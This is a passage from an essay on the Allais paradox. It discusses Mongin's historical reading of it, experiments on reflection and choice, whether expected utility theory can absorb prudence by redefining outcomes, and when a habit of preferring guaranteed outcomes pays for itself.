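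Philippe Mongin reconstructed this position in *The Allais Paradox* (2018), a history that shares its short title with Yudkowsky's post. Mongin shows that the original point of the Allais choices can't have been that people don't behave as expected utility theory predicts, though economists now usually treat them as evidence of that. Allais's main opponents at a 1952 conference in Paris, Paul Samuelson and Leonard Savage, were hardly claiming that people did behave that way, so it would have been useless to show them that ordinary people slip up. Samuelson thought the theory "rather insignificant" as an account of real people and defended it as an account of rational ones.

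Allais first defined a rational person minimally, as someone who ranks her options consistently, uses objective probabilities where she has them, and never prefers a stochastically dominated gamble. These conditions don't imply expected utility. But Samuelson and Savage could reply that Allais had assumed an answer to the question of whether rationality requires expected utility, just as they had with their axioms. So he proposed an "experimental definition of rationality", based on observing the choices of people whom everyone considers rational.

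On Mongin's reading, Allais cared less about whether a set of choices is consistent than about whether the chooser is a rational person. Such a person has thought the matter through, follows general rules she is prepared to defend, and doesn't change her mind when an opponent challenges her. If she is also very prudent, she will take a large certain sum over a gamble that might leave her with nothing. When every option is risky, she may reasonably choose the one with the higher average payoff.

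In 1952 Allais put questions of this kind to about a hundred people who were well trained in probability. Their answers were not analysed until the 1970s, when no utility function was found to fit the answers of anyone studied. Critics mocked the survey for treating professional reputations and exam results as proof of rationality. Mongin prefers to use the experiment itself to identify the rational people, by checking whether they stand by both their choices and the rules behind them.

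Between 1968 and 1979, a few researchers tested whether arguments or discussion would change people's choices, with mixed results. Kenneth MacCrimmon gave businesspeople written arguments for each side and then interviewed them. They moved towards the independence axiom, though the interviewer may have talked them into it. Slovic and Tversky found that their students mostly kept their Allais choices. They asked another group to rate the arguments before choosing, and that group tended to rate Allais's argument higher but then choose as expected utility theory requires. Herbert Moskowitz let people discuss the problem among themselves, and they also moved towards expected utility, although a substantial number stayed with Allais.

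So some people do keep the Allais choices after reflection. Mongin points out that this can support either of two conclusions. A rational person may depart from expected utility, or a very prudent one sometimes must. Allais was tempted by the stronger claim, but the evidence supports at most the weaker one, because prudent people could also follow rules that permit the other choices. (At least one of Allais's other arguments fails outright. Broome (1985), in *A mistaken argument against the expected utility theory of rationality*, found a mathematical error in it.)

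Allais's defence also has a gap. At the same conference, Samuelson gave what may have been the first argument for independence based on choices made in sequence, and Allais dismissed it as irrelevant. But if a rational person must be prepared to answer for her rules, she should be able to explain why she would pay a dollar to keep a dealer from offering her a million. She might say that she would stick to her plan and not pay. Allais's subjects never had to explain this because his survey didn't include that kind of case.

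### Costs counted, or choices renamed

A defender of expected utility can accept everything here except Allais's view. She will say that the flat hunter, the contented job seeker and the suspicious chooser all maximise expected utility once we include time, feelings and the chance of fraud. Could she treat Allais's prudent person the same way, by adding a value for security?

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, discuss this strategy of redefining outcomes, which the philosopher Richard Bradley has largely endorsed. The danger is that it can fit any choice, as unlimited redescription of feelings can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a parallel from ethics. Suppose someone thinks that acts are right because they accord with God's will. We can restate this as a theory about good results by ranking outcomes so that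 obedient acts always come out on top. The same acts are right under both theories, but the new one gives a different reason, which the believer would say is the wrong one.

The reply is informative when we can measure the cost without looking at the choice it is supposed to explain, and when changing the cost would change the choice. The flat hunter's case passes this test. If viewings cost her half a point instead of 2, her best threshold rises from 80 to 90, and if they cost 8 points, it falls to 60. We can test whether she is saving trouble by checking whether she gets choosier when an estate agent offers to drive her around. The suspicious chooser's case also passes, since she should switch to 1B if she can draw the ticket herself. The appeal to regret passes too, if the chooser's preference depends on whether she will learn what she missed.

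The case is different for a trustee who has plenty of time, trusts the draw, and takes 1A and 2B for a child who will never know. The defender of expected utility can add a "value of security" just large enough to produce those choices, but she can infer its size only from the choices themselves, so she has renamed them without explaining them. She does better to say openly that the trustee is wrong. Allais's follower shouldn't use the cases of time and fraud as support, because they hold equally well for people who reject her view of risk.

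### When the habit is worth what it loses

For someone who accepts expected utility as the standard, a habit of taking guarantees is worth keeping if it saves her more than it loses over all the times she uses it. Suppose she faces 100 small choices a year, and the habit loses her $4 on each compared with perfect calculation, or $400 in all. Calculating would take $1 worth of her time and cause her $2 worth of worry on each choice. One offer a year is also crooked, and the habit keeps her from losing $150 on it. The habit saves her $450 in total, leaving her $50 ahead.

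A single large choice can cancel a thousand years of these gains if the habit makes her turn down a gamble worth $50,000 more to her than the option she takes, after allowing for the falling value of extra money. She should therefore make an exception when the stakes are high and she can check the odds, as long as she can recognise such cases easily. The Allais gambles are about as easy to recognise as any, because their prizes and chances are stated.

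She should also compare the habit with what she would actually do without it. If she would calculate badly, or would lie awake after every gamble, the habit loses less than it seems to. But the worry has to be real, and she should check whether something that gives up less would relieve it. Someone who can't sleep before the result of a draw might only need to avoid hearing about the draw until it is over.

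Finally, she may not be able to make exceptions. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, considers judging motives themselves by their usefulness, and a motive can't always be set aside for a single choice. Suppose the caution that makes her take 1A has also kept her from betting her pension on a friend's restaurant, and she couldn't lose that caution in one case without losing it in the other. Then she has reason to stay as she is. Taking 1A may still be a mistake by the standard of expected utility, and she can admit this, as Kate admits that she works too hard.
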